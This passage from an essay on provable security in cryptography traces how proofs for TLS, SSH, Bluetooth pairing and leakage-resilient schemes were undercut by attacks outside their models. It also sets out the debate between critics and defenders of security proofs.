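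The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, responded by computing a tag even after bad padding, to get "(nearly) uniform timing". In a thread on the *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (2003), Möller suggested changing the protocol itself, so that the sender would add the padding before computing the tag and the receiver could check the tag before the padding, but the next version of TLS kept the old order.

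That version was TLS 1.1, which Dierks and Rescorla (2006) specified in *The TLS Protocol*. It gave each message a separate starting value and required processing time to be "essentially the same" whether or not the padding was correct. Software that finds bad padding can't tell where the message ends, so they suggested treating the padding as empty and computing the tag from everything else. They acknowledged that this left a "small timing channel" but did not believe anyone could exploit it.

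The next proof covered the format TLS actually used. In *Tag Size Does Matter* (2011), Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton noted that Krawczyk's variant "does not arise in TLS" and included the padding in their analysis. Their security definition was also stricter than the usual one. Because TLS lets senders add extra padding to disguise a message's length, the adversary may choose two messages of different lengths and still must not be able to tell which one the sender encrypted.

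Working out the proof also exposed a new attack. If a message, its tag and at least one byte of padding fit into a single block, an attacker can distinguish an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". Ordinary TLS connections were safe because standard tags were at least 160 bits long and blocks were at most 128, but a published extension to TLS allowed 80-bit tags. Paterson and colleagues knew of no vulnerable software yet, and they alerted the people responsible for the standard.

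They also acknowledged that the proof assumed all decryption failures look the same to the attacker, in timing as well as in wording. When Shrimpton gave a talk on the work a few months later, the answer to whether TLS is provably secure was yes, with caveats. The first caveat, according to the Bristol Cryptography Blog's *A long answer to the simple question, "Is TLS provably secure?"* (2012), was that the answer depended on having the right model. Cryptography Engineering's *On the (provable) security of TLS* (2012) criticized TLS for still having the MAC "in the wrong place" and for a remedy that relied on programmers hiding the cause of every error.

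In *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), AlFardan and Paterson exploited the small timing difference that the 2006 standard had tolerated. When a receiver treats bad padding as empty, it computes the MAC over slightly more data. The MAC processes data in fixed-size chunks, so a few extra bytes sometimes require one more chunk. The resulting time difference is tiny, but an attacker can detect it by averaging many measurements. Another team had independently noticed the same effect but dismissed it as "too small to be measured over the network".

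The effort the attack required varied a great deal. Against OpenSSL, the basic version needed an attacker on the same local network and about 8.4 million connections to recover one block of text, and AlFardan and Paterson regarded this as a theoretical threat. They estimated that it would take about 8,200 connections per byte to recover a login cookie if malicious code in the victim's browser opened the connections. The attack was fully practical against DTLS, a version of TLS for uses such as voice calls, because DTLS can carry on after an error. Every implementation they examined was vulnerable to the new attacks or a variant, or in one case to an old attack.

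Paterson had co-written the 2011 proof. The 2013 paper says that the attacks do not contradict the earlier results but "relativize their applicability to practice", because real software failed to meet the assumption about uniform errors. The 2011 proof had a clear advantage over Krawczyk's 2001 analysis, which left out padding, because its weak point was a stated condition that anyone could test. But the condition was of little use to a website owner who could not tell whether the software met it. According to the researchers' page at Royal Holloway, people had believed CBC in TLS to be secure once programmers applied the known countermeasures.

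The condition was hard to meet. The security blog ImperialViolet (2013) explained that a proper repair had to make the program execute the same instructions and access the same memory locations whatever the decrypted data contained. It warned against removing only the most obvious leaks, because attackers could amplify the small differences that remained.

Krawczyk's other simplification was to assume fresh starting values, but those in TLS 1.0 were predictable. Cryptographers had known about this weakness for years, and TLS 1.1 had removed it, but the old version remained in wide use. In 2011 Duong and Rizzo exploited the weakness in their BEAST attack. Koblitz and Menezes, who present this history as a repeating cycle of proofs and attacks, add a case from 2014. SSL 3.0, the oldest version still in use, did not specify what the padding bytes should contain, and the POODLE attack exploited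 this.

Better designs existed throughout, but people were slow to adopt them. TLS 1.2 offered newer modes that combine encryption and authentication in one algorithm, but only 11.4% of 200,000 surveyed websites supported TLS 1.2 in January 2013. TLS 1.3 dropped CBC in 2018 and allows only these combined modes, such as Galois Counter Mode. The receiver now checks a message's integrity before acting on anything it has decrypted, so it has no separate padding error to hide. Dierks and Rescorla's TLS 1.1 standard is now classified as "Historic". The current edition of TLS 1.3 is the Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026).

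### SSH: messages that arrive in pieces

Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre analysed SSH in 2002 and found that, strictly as specified, it failed the usual definition of security. Its starting values were predictable, so an adversary who could choose messages could tell which of two messages the sender had encrypted. They proposed several small modifications and proved the modified versions secure. Their definition improved on earlier ones by giving the sender and receiver a memory, which the model needed because SSH numbers its messages and includes the number when it computes the tag.

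In that model, the adversary hands the receiver a complete encrypted message and gets back either its contents or a single type of error. On a real network, data arrive in pieces, and the receiver has to work out where each message ends. SSH puts each message's length at the beginning and encrypts it to make message boundaries harder for an eavesdropper to see. The receiver therefore has to decrypt the length and act on it before it can check the tag.

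Albrecht, Paterson and Watson turned this into an attack in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009). The attacker captures an encrypted block and sends it again as the start of a new message. The receiver decrypts it and reads part of the secret text as the message's length. The attacker then sends more data a little at a time and sees how much the receiver accepts before it reports an error. That amount reveals the length, and with it part of the secret text.

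The simplest form of the attack would always recover 32 bits of text, but the attacker would have to send about two gigabytes on average. OpenSSH, which ran on more than 80% of SSH servers at the time, rejected implausible lengths to protect against overload. This reduced the probability of recovering 32 bits to 2⁻¹⁸, or about one in 262,000. But the length checks also created a new leak, because the attacker could tell which check had failed. A second version of the attack used this leak to recover 14 bits with a probability of 2⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16,000.

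The attack recovers 14 bits only as often as random guessing would, but the attacker, unlike someone guessing, knows when the result is right. It recovers 32 bits about 16,000 times as often as guessing. Each failure breaks the connection, so the danger is greatest when a program reconnects automatically and sends the same password again. This leak is a serious failure by the standards of the 2002 definition, under which an adversary should learn practically nothing. The same techniques also worked against one of the modified versions that Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre had proved secure.

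A British government advisory recommended switching from CBC to counter mode, and the main SSH programs did so. Counter mode resisted the attack, but Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, pointed out that the existing proof gave no reason to expect this, because the 2002 paper had covered counter mode using the same definition that turned out to be inadequate for CBC. Paterson and Watson wrote a new definition in which the adversary can deliver messages in fragments and the decrypted length determines how much data the receiver waits for. They proved SSH's counter mode secure under this definition.

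In 2012 Boldyreva, Degabriele, Paterson and Stam extended this approach from SSH to encryption schemes in general. They also defined two goals that SSH's designers had cared about: hiding where messages begin and end, and preventing an attacker from making the receiver wait indefinitely for data. The second goal requires the receiver to produce some output after a limited amount of data. They showed that a single scheme could achieve both goals along with confidentiality, with little overhead.

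In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (2016), Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues measured how many SSH servers were still vulnerable to such attacks. Their first scan of the internet found roughly 17 million SSH servers. Of these, 130,980 ran old versions of OpenSSH that were probably still vulnerable to the 2009 attack. Another 886,449 ran old versions of Dropbear, a smaller SSH program, that were vulnerable to a variant of it.

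They also found an attack that worked despite OpenSSH's 2009 patch. After the patch, a server that read an implausible length kept accepting data up to a fixed maximum before reporting an error, so counting the data no longer helped an attacker. But a plausible length made the server compute an additional tag, which took measurable time. This left about 20,000 more servers vulnerable.

OpenSSH patched its software again on the researchers' advice. In a later lecture, *Attacks and security notions for the SSH secure channel*, Paterson conceded that their recommended patch "actually made things significantly worse". It evened out the total amount of computation but not when the server did it. A further release in March 2017 fixed only some of the remaining problems. By then OpenSSH no longer offered CBC by default, which protected most users more than any of the patches did.

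In the 2016 paper, Albrecht and colleagues also corrected a technical flaw in the 2012 definition and added a requirement that attackers must not be able to forge or alter messages. They then proved three newer encryption options secure, using detailed descriptions extracted from OpenSSH's code, which narrowed the gap between the scheme in the theorem and the program people run. They noticed that in one option the software decrypted a message before comparing its tag. They knew of no attack that used this, but OpenSSH corrected it.

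None of the three options met the stricter 2012 goals, which were to hide message boundaries from an active attacker and to limit how long a receiver waits. Two of them, including Galois Counter Mode, send the length unencrypted, so the receiver doesn't have to act on decrypted data too early, but anyone watching can see where each message ends.

Even the stronger proofs covered only the part of SSH that runs once both sides have their keys. In December 2023 Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk of Ruhr University Bochum announced the Terrapin attack, which affects ChaCha20-Poly1305, one of the options proved secure in 2016. By interfering with the unencrypted exchange that sets up a connection, an attacker can put the two sides' message counters out of step and then delete messages from the start of the encrypted part without either side noticing. The 2016 proof didn't cover this attack because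 its definition of security assumes that the counters agree at the start.

### Bluetooth: a coordinate the proof could not express

Lindell's 2009 proof did not match the Bluetooth pairing standard because Lindell treated the curve points that the two devices exchange as elements of an abstract group, which are defined only by how they combine. These elements have no coordinates, so he could not express the standard's rule of using only a point's first coordinate, and his version used the whole element.

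In Lindell's version, an intruder who alters any part of a point changes the numbers on the screens, and the owner sees a mismatch with probability 0.999999. Under the actual standard, an intruder can alter the second coordinate and both screens still agree. Biham and Neumann's altered points don't lie on the Bluetooth curve, but a device applies the usual formulas to them anyway and gets a predictable result whenever its secret number is even. Both secret numbers are even in a quarter of pairings, which explains the success rate.

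Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations. They consider proofs that ignore the structure of the group riskier than proofs that treat a hash function as perfectly random. However, Lindell's theorem does contain a remedy, because his version computed the numbers from both coordinates. If the standard had done the same, the owner would almost certainly have noticed this attack.

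## Can a security model be widened to cover the attacks it missed?

Paterson and Watson repaired the security definition for SSH by letting the attacker in the model deliver a message in fragments, as real attackers already could. Physical leakage is harder to add, because a definition that listed running time and power use would miss any channel discovered later. Cryptographers therefore looked for a way to describe leakage without specifying its source.

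The main tool is the leakage function. What an attacker measures on a device depends on the secret inside it, so the model treats a measurement as a function f that takes the secret as input and returns some information. The adversary chooses f. It could return the first ten bits of the key, the number of ones in it, or the result of a long calculation. Without a limit, the adversary would choose the function that returns the whole key, and no scheme could be secure. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Dziembowski and Pietrzak, 2008) therefore limits the output to λ bits, where λ is much smaller than the length of the secret.

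If a key has 256 bits and λ is 128, the adversary may learn any 128 bits of information about the key, in any form. The key's min-entropy measures how hard it is to guess in one attempt. Brydon notes that δ bits of leakage reduce min-entropy by at most δ bits on average, so the best single guess after the leak still has only about a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right.

A key that is hard to guess doesn't always make a scheme secure. For a signature scheme like Schnorr's, the best known attack on a 256-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, but someone who already knows the first half of the key can find the rest in about 2⁶⁴. Designers therefore need schemes that stay secure when part of the key leaks. Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues built such schemes for signatures, encryption and two other basic tasks in *Efficient Public-Key Cryptography in the Presence of Key Leakage* (2010).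 Their schemes are reasonably efficient and can tolerate leakage arbitrarily close to the full length of the key.

### Leakage that continues

A limit on total leakage suits a device that leaks once, but a smart card may leak every time someone uses it. At 128 bits per use, a fixed 256-bit key could leak completely in two uses. Dziembowski and Pietrzak designed a stream cipher, which stretches a short key into a long sequence of random-looking bits, and made it change its secret state as it runs.

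Changing the state is not enough, because the adversary may choose any efficiently computable function, including one that computes the state the device will reach many rounds later. The adversary could leak a different piece of that future state in each round and would have all of it by the time the device got there. No power meter behaves like this, but the definition allows it, so the proof has to account for it.

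Dziembowski and Pietrzak excluded this attack by assuming that only computation leaks information, so memory the device isn't using reveals nothing. The assumption comes from Micali and Reyzin's *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004), an early general theory of side channels. The stream cipher keeps its secret in two parts and uses them in alternate rounds. The leakage function therefore receives only one part at a time and can't calculate future states that depend on both. They proved that the next output looks random even to an adversary who has received λ bits from every earlier round. The total leakage over the life of the device can be far larger than the key.

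The tolerable λ depends on how hard it is to break a component inside the cipher. If breaking it is extremely hard, λ may be a constant fraction of the state, but under weaker assumptions the theorem guarantees only a logarithmic amount, which could be a few bits. The assumption that unused memory doesn't leak also fails in a cold-boot attack, where someone reads a computer's memory chips shortly after the power goes off, while they still hold data. Dodis and colleagues point out that this exposes memory the device never accessed.

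### Probes on a circuit

In *Private Circuits* (2003), Ishai, Sahai and Wagner model an attacker who puts needles on a chip and reads at most t wires per clock cycle, and who may move the needles between cycles. They justify the limit by cost, since a probing station with five needles is considerably more expensive than one with a single needle. They would have preferred to protect against an attacker who sees every wire, but that is impossible in general. It would require a universal method of hiding how a program works from someone who holds its code, and cryptographers had already proved that no such method exists.

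The defence is a form of masking, which splits each secret bit into several random-looking shares. The circuit replaces every bit with 2t + 1 shares. It picks 2t of them at random and sets the last so that the number of ones is odd if the original bit was 1 and even if it was 0. With t = 1, a 1 might become 0, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 1, and any two of the three shares reveal nothing about the original bit.

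The circuit then has to calculate with the shares without ever reassembling a bit. To flip a bit, it flips one share. To combine two bits with AND, it multiplies every share of the first by every share of the second and uses fresh random bits to hide the intermediate sums. A wire in this step can depend on two shares of the same bit, so t needles can reveal up to 2t shares, and the one remaining share keeps the bit secret. Each AND takes 9 multiplications to protect against one needle and 441 to protect against ten. In general, a circuit of n gates grows to a size proportional to nt².

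Ishai and colleagues proved that the needles then give an attacker no extra information, because anyone could generate equally convincing wire readings from the circuit's inputs and outputs alone. Engineers had already proposed similar splitting schemes without proofs, and other researchers had broken some of them.

The theorem applies to any circuit, but real attackers rarely read single wires. A power recording reflects activity across the whole chip, and Dodis and colleagues object that the probing model doesn't cover an attacker who learns how many of the bits are ones. In 2014 Duc, Dziembowski and Faust largely closed this gap. They proved that a circuit that resists an attacker who probes enough wires also resists one who gets a reading of every wire, provided the readings are noisy enough. To use that result, an engineer has to find out how noisy the readings from a particular chip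 are.

### Allowed changes to the key

*A Theoretical Treatment of Related-Key Attacks* (Bellare and Kohno, 2003) shows most clearly why a definition must leave something out. In the paper, Φ is the set of key changes an attacker may request. The attacker picks a change φ from Φ and a message x, and receives x encrypted under the changed key φ(K). The cipher is secure for Φ if no attacker with realistic resources can tell these answers from those of an ideal cipher, which has an independent random scrambling for every key.

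DES fails this test with two queries. Flipping every bit of the key and message also flips every bit of the output. An attacker who may request encryptions under both the original and flipped keys can check for this pattern, which an ideal cipher would almost never produce.

Suppose Φ contains every possible change to the key. One of them replaces the key with a fixed value, such as all zeros. The attacker requests an encryption under that key, computes the same encryption independently and compares the two. With 128-bit blocks, this distinguishes any cipher from the ideal one except with a probability of one in 2¹²⁸. The attacker has learned nothing about the real key and found no weakness in the cipher, but since every cipher fails, the definition can't help anyone choose a good one. A claim of limited AI capability would have the same problem if its class of methods included fine-tuning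 that teaches the model the skill in question.

Forbidding fixed keys isn't enough. Cryptographers commonly consider two families of changes to the key, flipping chosen bits and adding a chosen number. The earlier example from Daemen and Rijmen, in which one change of each type reveals the last bit of the key, works for almost every other bit too. Bellare and Kohno show that an attacker who is allowed to use both families can recover a 256-bit key from practically any cipher in 511 queries.

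Either family is achievable by itself, at least for an ideal cipher. If the attacker uses r different key changes and tries r′ keys on a computer, Bellare and Kohno prove that the advantage is at most

r × r′ / 2ᵏ,

where k is the length of the key in bits. With a 256-bit key, 2⁴⁰ related keys and 2¹⁰⁰ trial keys, the bound is 2⁻¹¹⁶. They describe the boundary between possible and impossible goals as thin, and nobody looking at the two families would guess that only their combination is fatal.

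An ideal cipher exists only on paper, so this theorem shows that the goal is reasonable but leaves open whether a real cipher meets it. Luby and Rackoff had proved one classic method of building ciphers secure under the ordinary definition. If each round uses an independent key, however, that method fails against attacks that flip bits of the key, no matter how many rounds it has. In 2010 cryptographers produced the first designs that resist a useful range of related-key attacks under a standard assumption, but these were too slow for practical use.

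The definition helped designers of larger schemes much sooner. A designer who wants to save space by using K, K + 1 and K + 2 instead of three independent keys can prove that the scheme is secure if the cipher resists related-key attacks using those three keys. This is a much weaker requirement than resistance to related-key attacks in general, and cryptanalysts can examine it directly.

### Proofs that allow for errors

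Researchers have also proved schemes secure against faults by specifying which errors may occur. In 2009 Coron and Mandal studied PSS, a method of preparing a message for an RSA signature that mixes in a fresh random number. The RSA fault attack needs either the correct signature or the exact prepared message. An attacker who has only a faulty PSS signature can't work out the prepared message, because only a correct signature reveals the random number. They proved PSS secure against faults that make the result of half of the calculation random, assuming that RSA is hard to invert and that the hash functions behave ideally.

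Attackers can also cause errors that aren't random. In 2012 Fouque and colleagues showed that in a common implementation of RSA, a fault that forces a small part of the calculation to a fixed value can expose the key even with PSS. Two years later, Barthe and colleagues proved that an added countermeasure protects against a large class of such non-random faults. Coron and Mandal's theorem remained correct, but a manufacturer who read it as protection against faults in general would have been wrong about at least some products.

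Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues aimed for more generality in *Private Circuits II* (2006) by allowing the attacker to alter an unlimited number of wires over time, anywhere in the circuit. Earlier work had needed some part that nobody could tamper with. Their transformed circuit erases its memory when it detects serious tampering. This protects the secret but lets an attacker make the device useless, which is a more acceptable risk for a bank card than for a pacemaker.

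### Can anyone check the bound?

Koblitz and Menezes reject the leakage-resilience programme almost entirely. A typical theorem assumes that at most half the bits of a private key leak, and they question whether anyone could be sure that every attack on a real device will stay within that limit. The amount of leakage depends on how the manufacturer built the chip, how close the attacker gets and how the rest of the system works, none of which the protocol designer controls. They expect such theorems to give practitioners a false sense of security.

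They also argue that protection against leakage can make a scheme worse. The modified version is usually slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more places to attack and makes practical countermeasures harder to add. For example, the encryption scheme RCB was designed to be leakage-resilient, but other researchers broke it without using any side channel. The break shows that designing for leakage can distract from ordinary security, though one case doesn't show that complexity was to blame.

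In an earlier paper, *Another look at security definitions* (2013), Koblitz and Menezes complained that even elegant definitions miss many types of attack. They concluded that modeling side channels formally is hopeless and that engineers must use specific countermeasures. Some people who worked on the theory also had doubts. Brydon quotes Daniel Wichs, who co-authored the 2010 schemes with Dodis, as writing that the proposed model "may still not be the 'right one.'"

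A designer who is unsure of the leakage bound can't always solve the problem with a bigger safety margin. Using n copies of a scheme doesn't always multiply the leakage it tolerates by n. *On the Insecurity of Parallel Repetition for Leakage Resilience* (2010) describes an encryption scheme that tolerates ℓ leaked bits on its own, but when n copies each protect one share of the message, nℓ leaked bits break the combined system.

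Standaert, Pereira and Yu, in *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography Under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions* (2013), agree that the usual bounds are unrealistic but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They cite an attack in which the researcher stored more than 1.5 gigabits of power measurements, so a bound of a few hundred bits on the leakage function's output doesn't describe such recordings.

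Most of those gigabits are noise or repetition, and theorists had answered that only the reduction in uncertainty about the key needs a limit. Standaert and colleagues think that limit is also hard to guarantee. Suppose a chip runs the ten rounds of AES with a 128-bit key, and each round reveals how many bits of the intermediate result are ones. Each count gives up to about seven bits of information, so by their rough estimate a single noiseless recording could remove around 70 bits of uncertainty. An attacker could not easily use all of this in practice, because predicting the middle rounds requires guessing the whole key at once. The assumption therefore requires more than resistance to known attacks, and it is harder to check.

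Standaert and colleagues proposed a different assumption, "simulatable leakage", which a laboratory can test. The tester gets the inputs and outputs of some encryptions, together with power recordings that are either genuine or faked without the real key. If nobody can tell which, the genuine recordings reveal nothing useful about the key beyond what the inputs and outputs already show. To make a fake, they used an identical chip with a different key. They joined the first half of a recording that began with the right input to the second half of one that ended with the right output.

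They used this assumption to prove that a simple generator of random-looking bits is secure. The attacker's advantage grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, so a small error in the simulation adds little even over many rounds. They did not expect the assumption to hold for cheap unprotected microcontrollers. For faster hardware, they cited a public contest in which even the best attack had practically no chance of finding the key from fewer than about ten measured encryptions.

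They also invited others to break it, and in 2014 Longo, Martin and colleagues did. They could recognise the fakes because the two halves of a joined recording did not match as well as the halves of a genuine one. They then suggested better ways to make fakes. Their experiment had refuted the original assumption within about a year. No comparable experiment could have refuted the claim that a device leaks at most half its key to any attacker.

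This answers part of the objection from Koblitz and Menezes. Researchers can come to trust a testable leakage assumption as they came to trust the hardness of factoring, through failed attempts to refute it. But failed attempts at factoring are evidence of security for every user of RSA, whereas every model of chip leaks differently, and a laboratory's result applies only to the chips it measured with the equipment it had. Koblitz and Menezes are right that a theorem can't supply this evidence. They go too far in calling formal models hopeless, since engineers can use the masking theorem to work out what to measure and how much protection each additional share can add.

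### Cheaper masking and leakage-resistant modes

Later work has concentrated on efficiency. Masking still takes time proportional to t². Coron and Spignoli, in *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* (2021), improved an alternative from the 2003 paper, in which the circuit moves values randomly among many wires. Their method takes time proportional to t, but their version for AES becomes faster than masking only at about 6,000 probes, far more than any attacker would place on a chip.

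Designers can also change how a scheme uses its cipher, so that the attacker gets fewer useful measurements. Pereira, Peters and Standaert (2023), in *Mode-Level Side-Channel Countermeasures*, estimate that if each encryption leaks λ bits about an n-bit key, an attacker needs about n/λ encryptions to find the key. If a chip leaks a tenth of a bit each time, finding a 128-bit key would take about 1,280 encryptions. A leakage-resistant mode replaces the key long before then. In the basic design, it does so after only two different inputs.

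The long-term key that starts this process still needs strong and expensive protection, but most of the work can run on faster, less protected hardware. This relies on the engineering claim that protecting a key against a few measurements is cheaper than protecting it against an unlimited number. Pereira and colleagues consider that claim well supported.

Their definitions treat forgery and secrecy separately because leakage affects the two differently. A device can prevent forgeries even if some of its intermediate values leak completely. It can't protect secrecy as fully, because it has to handle the message itself, and an attacker who measures that step may be able to tell which of two messages the device is encrypting. Pereira and colleagues say it remains an open problem whether anyone can formalise strong protection against this.

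They also chose not to require full secrecy when a device mistakenly reuses a nonce, a number that should be different for every message. A definition could in theory cover both this mistake and leakage, but to meet it a device would need strong protection for every use of the cipher, and the savings would disappear. They settled on a weaker goal, in which reusing a nonce must not endanger later messages that use a fresh one.

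Some of these ideas have reached a public standard. In August 2025 the US standards agency NIST published its standard for encryption on small devices, based on the Ascon family of algorithms. Ascon mixes in the long-term key at the start and end of each message, so manufacturers can focus their strongest protection on those two steps, but they still have to measure how much their own chips leak.

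## What do critics say that security proofs are worth, and what do defenders reply?

Koblitz and Menezes objected to security proofs in general long before they objected to leakage resilience. In *Another Look at “Provable Security”* (2004), written for mathematicians outside cryptography, they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the field and often leads to papers that are "confusing and misleading". Some leading cryptographers replied sharply, although the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests.

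### What the word "proof" suggests

In their 2019 survey, Koblitz and Menezes argue that the term "provable security" is misleading. Most readers take a proved theorem to be certain, but a security proof depends on its definitions and on an unproven assumption. Readers also expect a proof to be a long technical text that only specialists can follow, so they don't question it. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument", because an educated outsider may examine an argument and nobody assumes it is final.

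Critics also have a practical worry, that people stop looking for weaknesses once a protocol has a proof. A company may see no point in further testing, and its engineers may not know which idealised conditions the theorem requires. Some cryptographers have encouraged this attitude. Victor Shoup once wrote that a proof rules out even shortcuts nobody has imagined, leaving only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". Manger's attack on RSA-OAEP recovered messages without solving that problem, and Koblitz and Menezes say that history has proved Shoup wrong "again and again".

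Critics still see some value in security proofs. Writing one requires designers to be precise and complete about what their protocol does. A proof rules out certain categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on other attacks and on the assumptions. If the designers get stuck on the proof, the obstacle may point to a real weakness, and removing it can improve the protocol. Attackers can also use the theorem to avoid wasting time on attacks it rules out.

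A designer can also weaken a protocol by changing it to suit a proof. Many proofs treat a hash function as perfectly random, an idealisation called the random oracle model. Some cryptographers distrust this model and have redesigned schemes to avoid it. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin produced a version of RSA signatures whose proof doesn't need it. In their version, Bob can easily construct a key under which Alice's signature is valid, as in the lottery example, whereas ordinary RSA with a fixed public exponent resists this. Koblitz and Menezes found a similar pattern in protocols that use pairings, an operation on elliptic curves. Almost all the pairing protocols known to be directly vulnerable to fault attacks on that operation were designed to avoid random oracles, and the feature that allows their proofs also allows the attack.

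### The defence of rigour

In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Goldreich calls the critics' claims "utterly wrong", although he also dislikes the term "provable security". He argues mainly that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and almost always does something the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition about normal conditions is a poor guide and defences against particular known attacks are not enough. He concludes that cryptography needs clear definitions and rigorous inference even more than other sciences do.

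When a scheme with a correct proof fails, Goldreich blames the definition of security. One early definition of secure encryption required only that nobody could work out the key. A "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged meets that requirement. Another definition required that nobody could recover the whole message, and a cipher that hides only the second half satisfies it. Cryptographers proved schemes secure under definitions like these, other people broke the schemes, and some observers then blamed the proofs. He thinks the real advance of the 1980s was that researchers began to think carefully about what they were proving.

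The history of SSH supports him. Paterson and Watson could repair the definition because its assumption that messages arrive whole was explicit. If the designers had claimed only that SSH was well built, there would have been no condition to correct. In a defence of the method written with Jean Paul Degabriele, Paterson and Watson acknowledge the gap between theory and practice but point out that no science guarantees that its results are true, and that sciences change over time.

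Goldreich's defence is weaker on how a designer can know that a definition is complete. He says the only assumptions one can justify about an adversary concern its computing ability. But every definition also fixes what the adversary can see and do, and Kocher's timing attack needed a clock rather than unusual computing power. A designer can use rigour to work out what follows from a definition, but not to show that the definition includes every way of observing a machine. Goldreich accepts that a field's basic models rest on intuition, so he and his opponents nearly agree on this point.

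Goldreich is more persuasive when he objects to people who trust a modified scheme because the original had a proof. If the proof relied on the detail they removed, they have no reason to assume that the change is harmless. Lindell's Bluetooth proof, published three years later, relied on a detail that real devices left out.

The two sides disagree most clearly about artificial counterexamples. Researchers have constructed schemes that are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with any real hash function. Koblitz and Menezes point out that these schemes all break obvious rules of good design. They consider the model fairly safe because it has gone more than two decades without a realistic failure. Goldreich would abolish the model as a basis for security claims and keep it only as a sanity check. He warns that an attack that looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another,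 as happened with chosen-ciphertext attacks. Krawczyk's artificial cipher of 2001, which turned out to resemble the problem with TLS padding, is an example. For random oracles, however, the evidence so far supports Koblitz and Menezes.

Jonathan Katz, who co-wrote a textbook on modern cryptography, gave a different defense of security proofs. He called it "snobbery at its purest" to dismiss them because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes quote this with approval, but they disagree with the textbook's view that rigorous proofs have been turning cryptography from an art into a science. They think it is still as much an art as a science.

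Critics and defenders disagree less about errors in proofs than one might expect. Goldreich regards mistakes as a normal part of science and a reason to apply rigour more carefully. Koblitz and Menezes reply that cryptographers can't call proofs essential and then treat errors in them as unimportant. They blame much of the problem on the conference deadlines that authors and reviewers face, and on the fact that proofs often appear in appendices that reviewers don't have to read. Submissions to the field's main preprint archive grew from fewer than four papers a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018. Goldreich also says that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with rigorous analysis, which is plausible, though he gives no count.

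### Which failures lie outside the model?

Only some of the failures in the 2019 survey involve attacks outside the model. One such attack targets smart cards that encrypt a message block by block and return each encrypted block immediately. Standard definitions assume that the attacker submits the whole message before seeing any encrypted blocks. With CBC, an attacker who has seen one encrypted block can choose the next input based on it. Joux, Martinet and Valette showed that CBC is insecure against such an attacker, although it meets the standard definition.

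Many definitions also consider only one user. Suppose an attack has a one in a million chance of succeeding against any given user. An attacker who tries it on 100,000 users has nearly a one in ten chance of breaking into at least one account. The company that runs the service may find that risk unacceptable, even if each user accepts their own.

Other failures would have happened even with a perfect definition. In 2001 Claus Schnorr noticed that his blind signature scheme, which lets someone sign a message without seeing it, could be secure for several simultaneous users only if an algebraic problem was hard. Twenty years later, researchers found an efficient algorithm for that problem. A method for checking many RSA signatures together failed because its proof assumed that all the messages were different, while the definition allowed repeats. An attacker could use repeats to get a message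 accepted that nobody had signed.

A correct proof may also be too weak to exclude a practical attack. The designers of the signature scheme MQDSS proved a result about its security as the keys grow, then chose actual key sizes based on the best attacks they knew. They aimed for 128-bit security, but the proof did not guarantee that level at the key size they chose. In 2019 two researchers described a forgery that takes about 2⁹⁵ operations, roughly eight billion times fewer than 2¹²⁸.

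So the complaint that definitions lag behind attackers is about attacks outside the model. The complaints about weak assumptions, faulty proofs and loose bounds are about other faults. Weak assumptions call for more cryptanalysis, faulty proofs for better checking, and loose bounds for larger keys. The objection to the word "proof" applies to all four problems, because a customer who hears the word may overlook any of them.

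### Safety margins

Koblitz and Menezes recommend keeping some precautions that no proof requires, in case the security definition missed an attack. The 1984 definition of a secure signature doesn't require Alice to include her public key in the message she signs. If the standards had required it anyway, Bob could not have claimed her lottery prize by the usual method, because the message would contain her key instead of his. Timestamps would also have exposed him, since the certificate for his new key would be dated after the signature. Koblitz and Menezes admit that timestamps may be unreasonable where no reliable clock is available.

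Critics also describe what can happen when a designer removes a precaution because the security proof doesn't seem to need it. In 2005 Krawczyk published HMQV, a faster variant of MQV, a protocol for agreeing on a secret key. He left out MQV's check that the other party's public key is valid. The designers of MQV had included this check to stop a known attack, and that attack worked again on some versions of HMQV. The proof also had flaws, so this was not purely an attack outside the model. Keeping the check would have protected users whether the fault lay in the proof or the model.

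When the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised Schnorr signatures, it faced a similar choice about whether signers should include their public key in the data they hash. A published proof suggested that this was unnecessary even when many people use the scheme. Daniel Bernstein found an error in that proof thirteen years after its publication, and the task force made the step compulsory. Other researchers later proved that signers could safely leave the key out, but they had to make stronger assumptions to do so.

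Every precaution makes a protocol slower or more complicated, and designers can always think of another. Koblitz and Menezes don't offer a general rule for deciding which ones are worth adding.

### What observation can show

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why that decision is difficult. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a secure system must also withstand future attacks. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone could still guess it tomorrow.

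Let S be the set of systems that will never suffer a bad outcome, and let G be the set of systems that meet a designer's stated goals. The designer might make either of these claims:

Meeting the goals is sufficient for security: G ⊆ S.

Meeting the goals is necessary for security: S ⊆ G.

One successful attack on a system that meets the goals refutes the claim that the goals are sufficient. Herley says that the attacker then "steps outside" the model. To refute the claim that the goals are necessary, someone would have to find a system that does not meet them and will never fail. Nobody can observe that a system will never fail, so no evidence can count against the claim of necessity.

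A security proof usually supports a claim that a defence is sufficient, and such a claim can be corrected. Cryptographers assumed that attackers could see only inputs and outputs, and Kocher's measurements refuted this for real devices. But nobody can refute an assumption that attackers can do something, such as steal a file of scrambled passwords, because somebody might still do it even if nobody has so far.

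As a result, precautions accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone who followed it for 100 accounts with reasonably strong passwords would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

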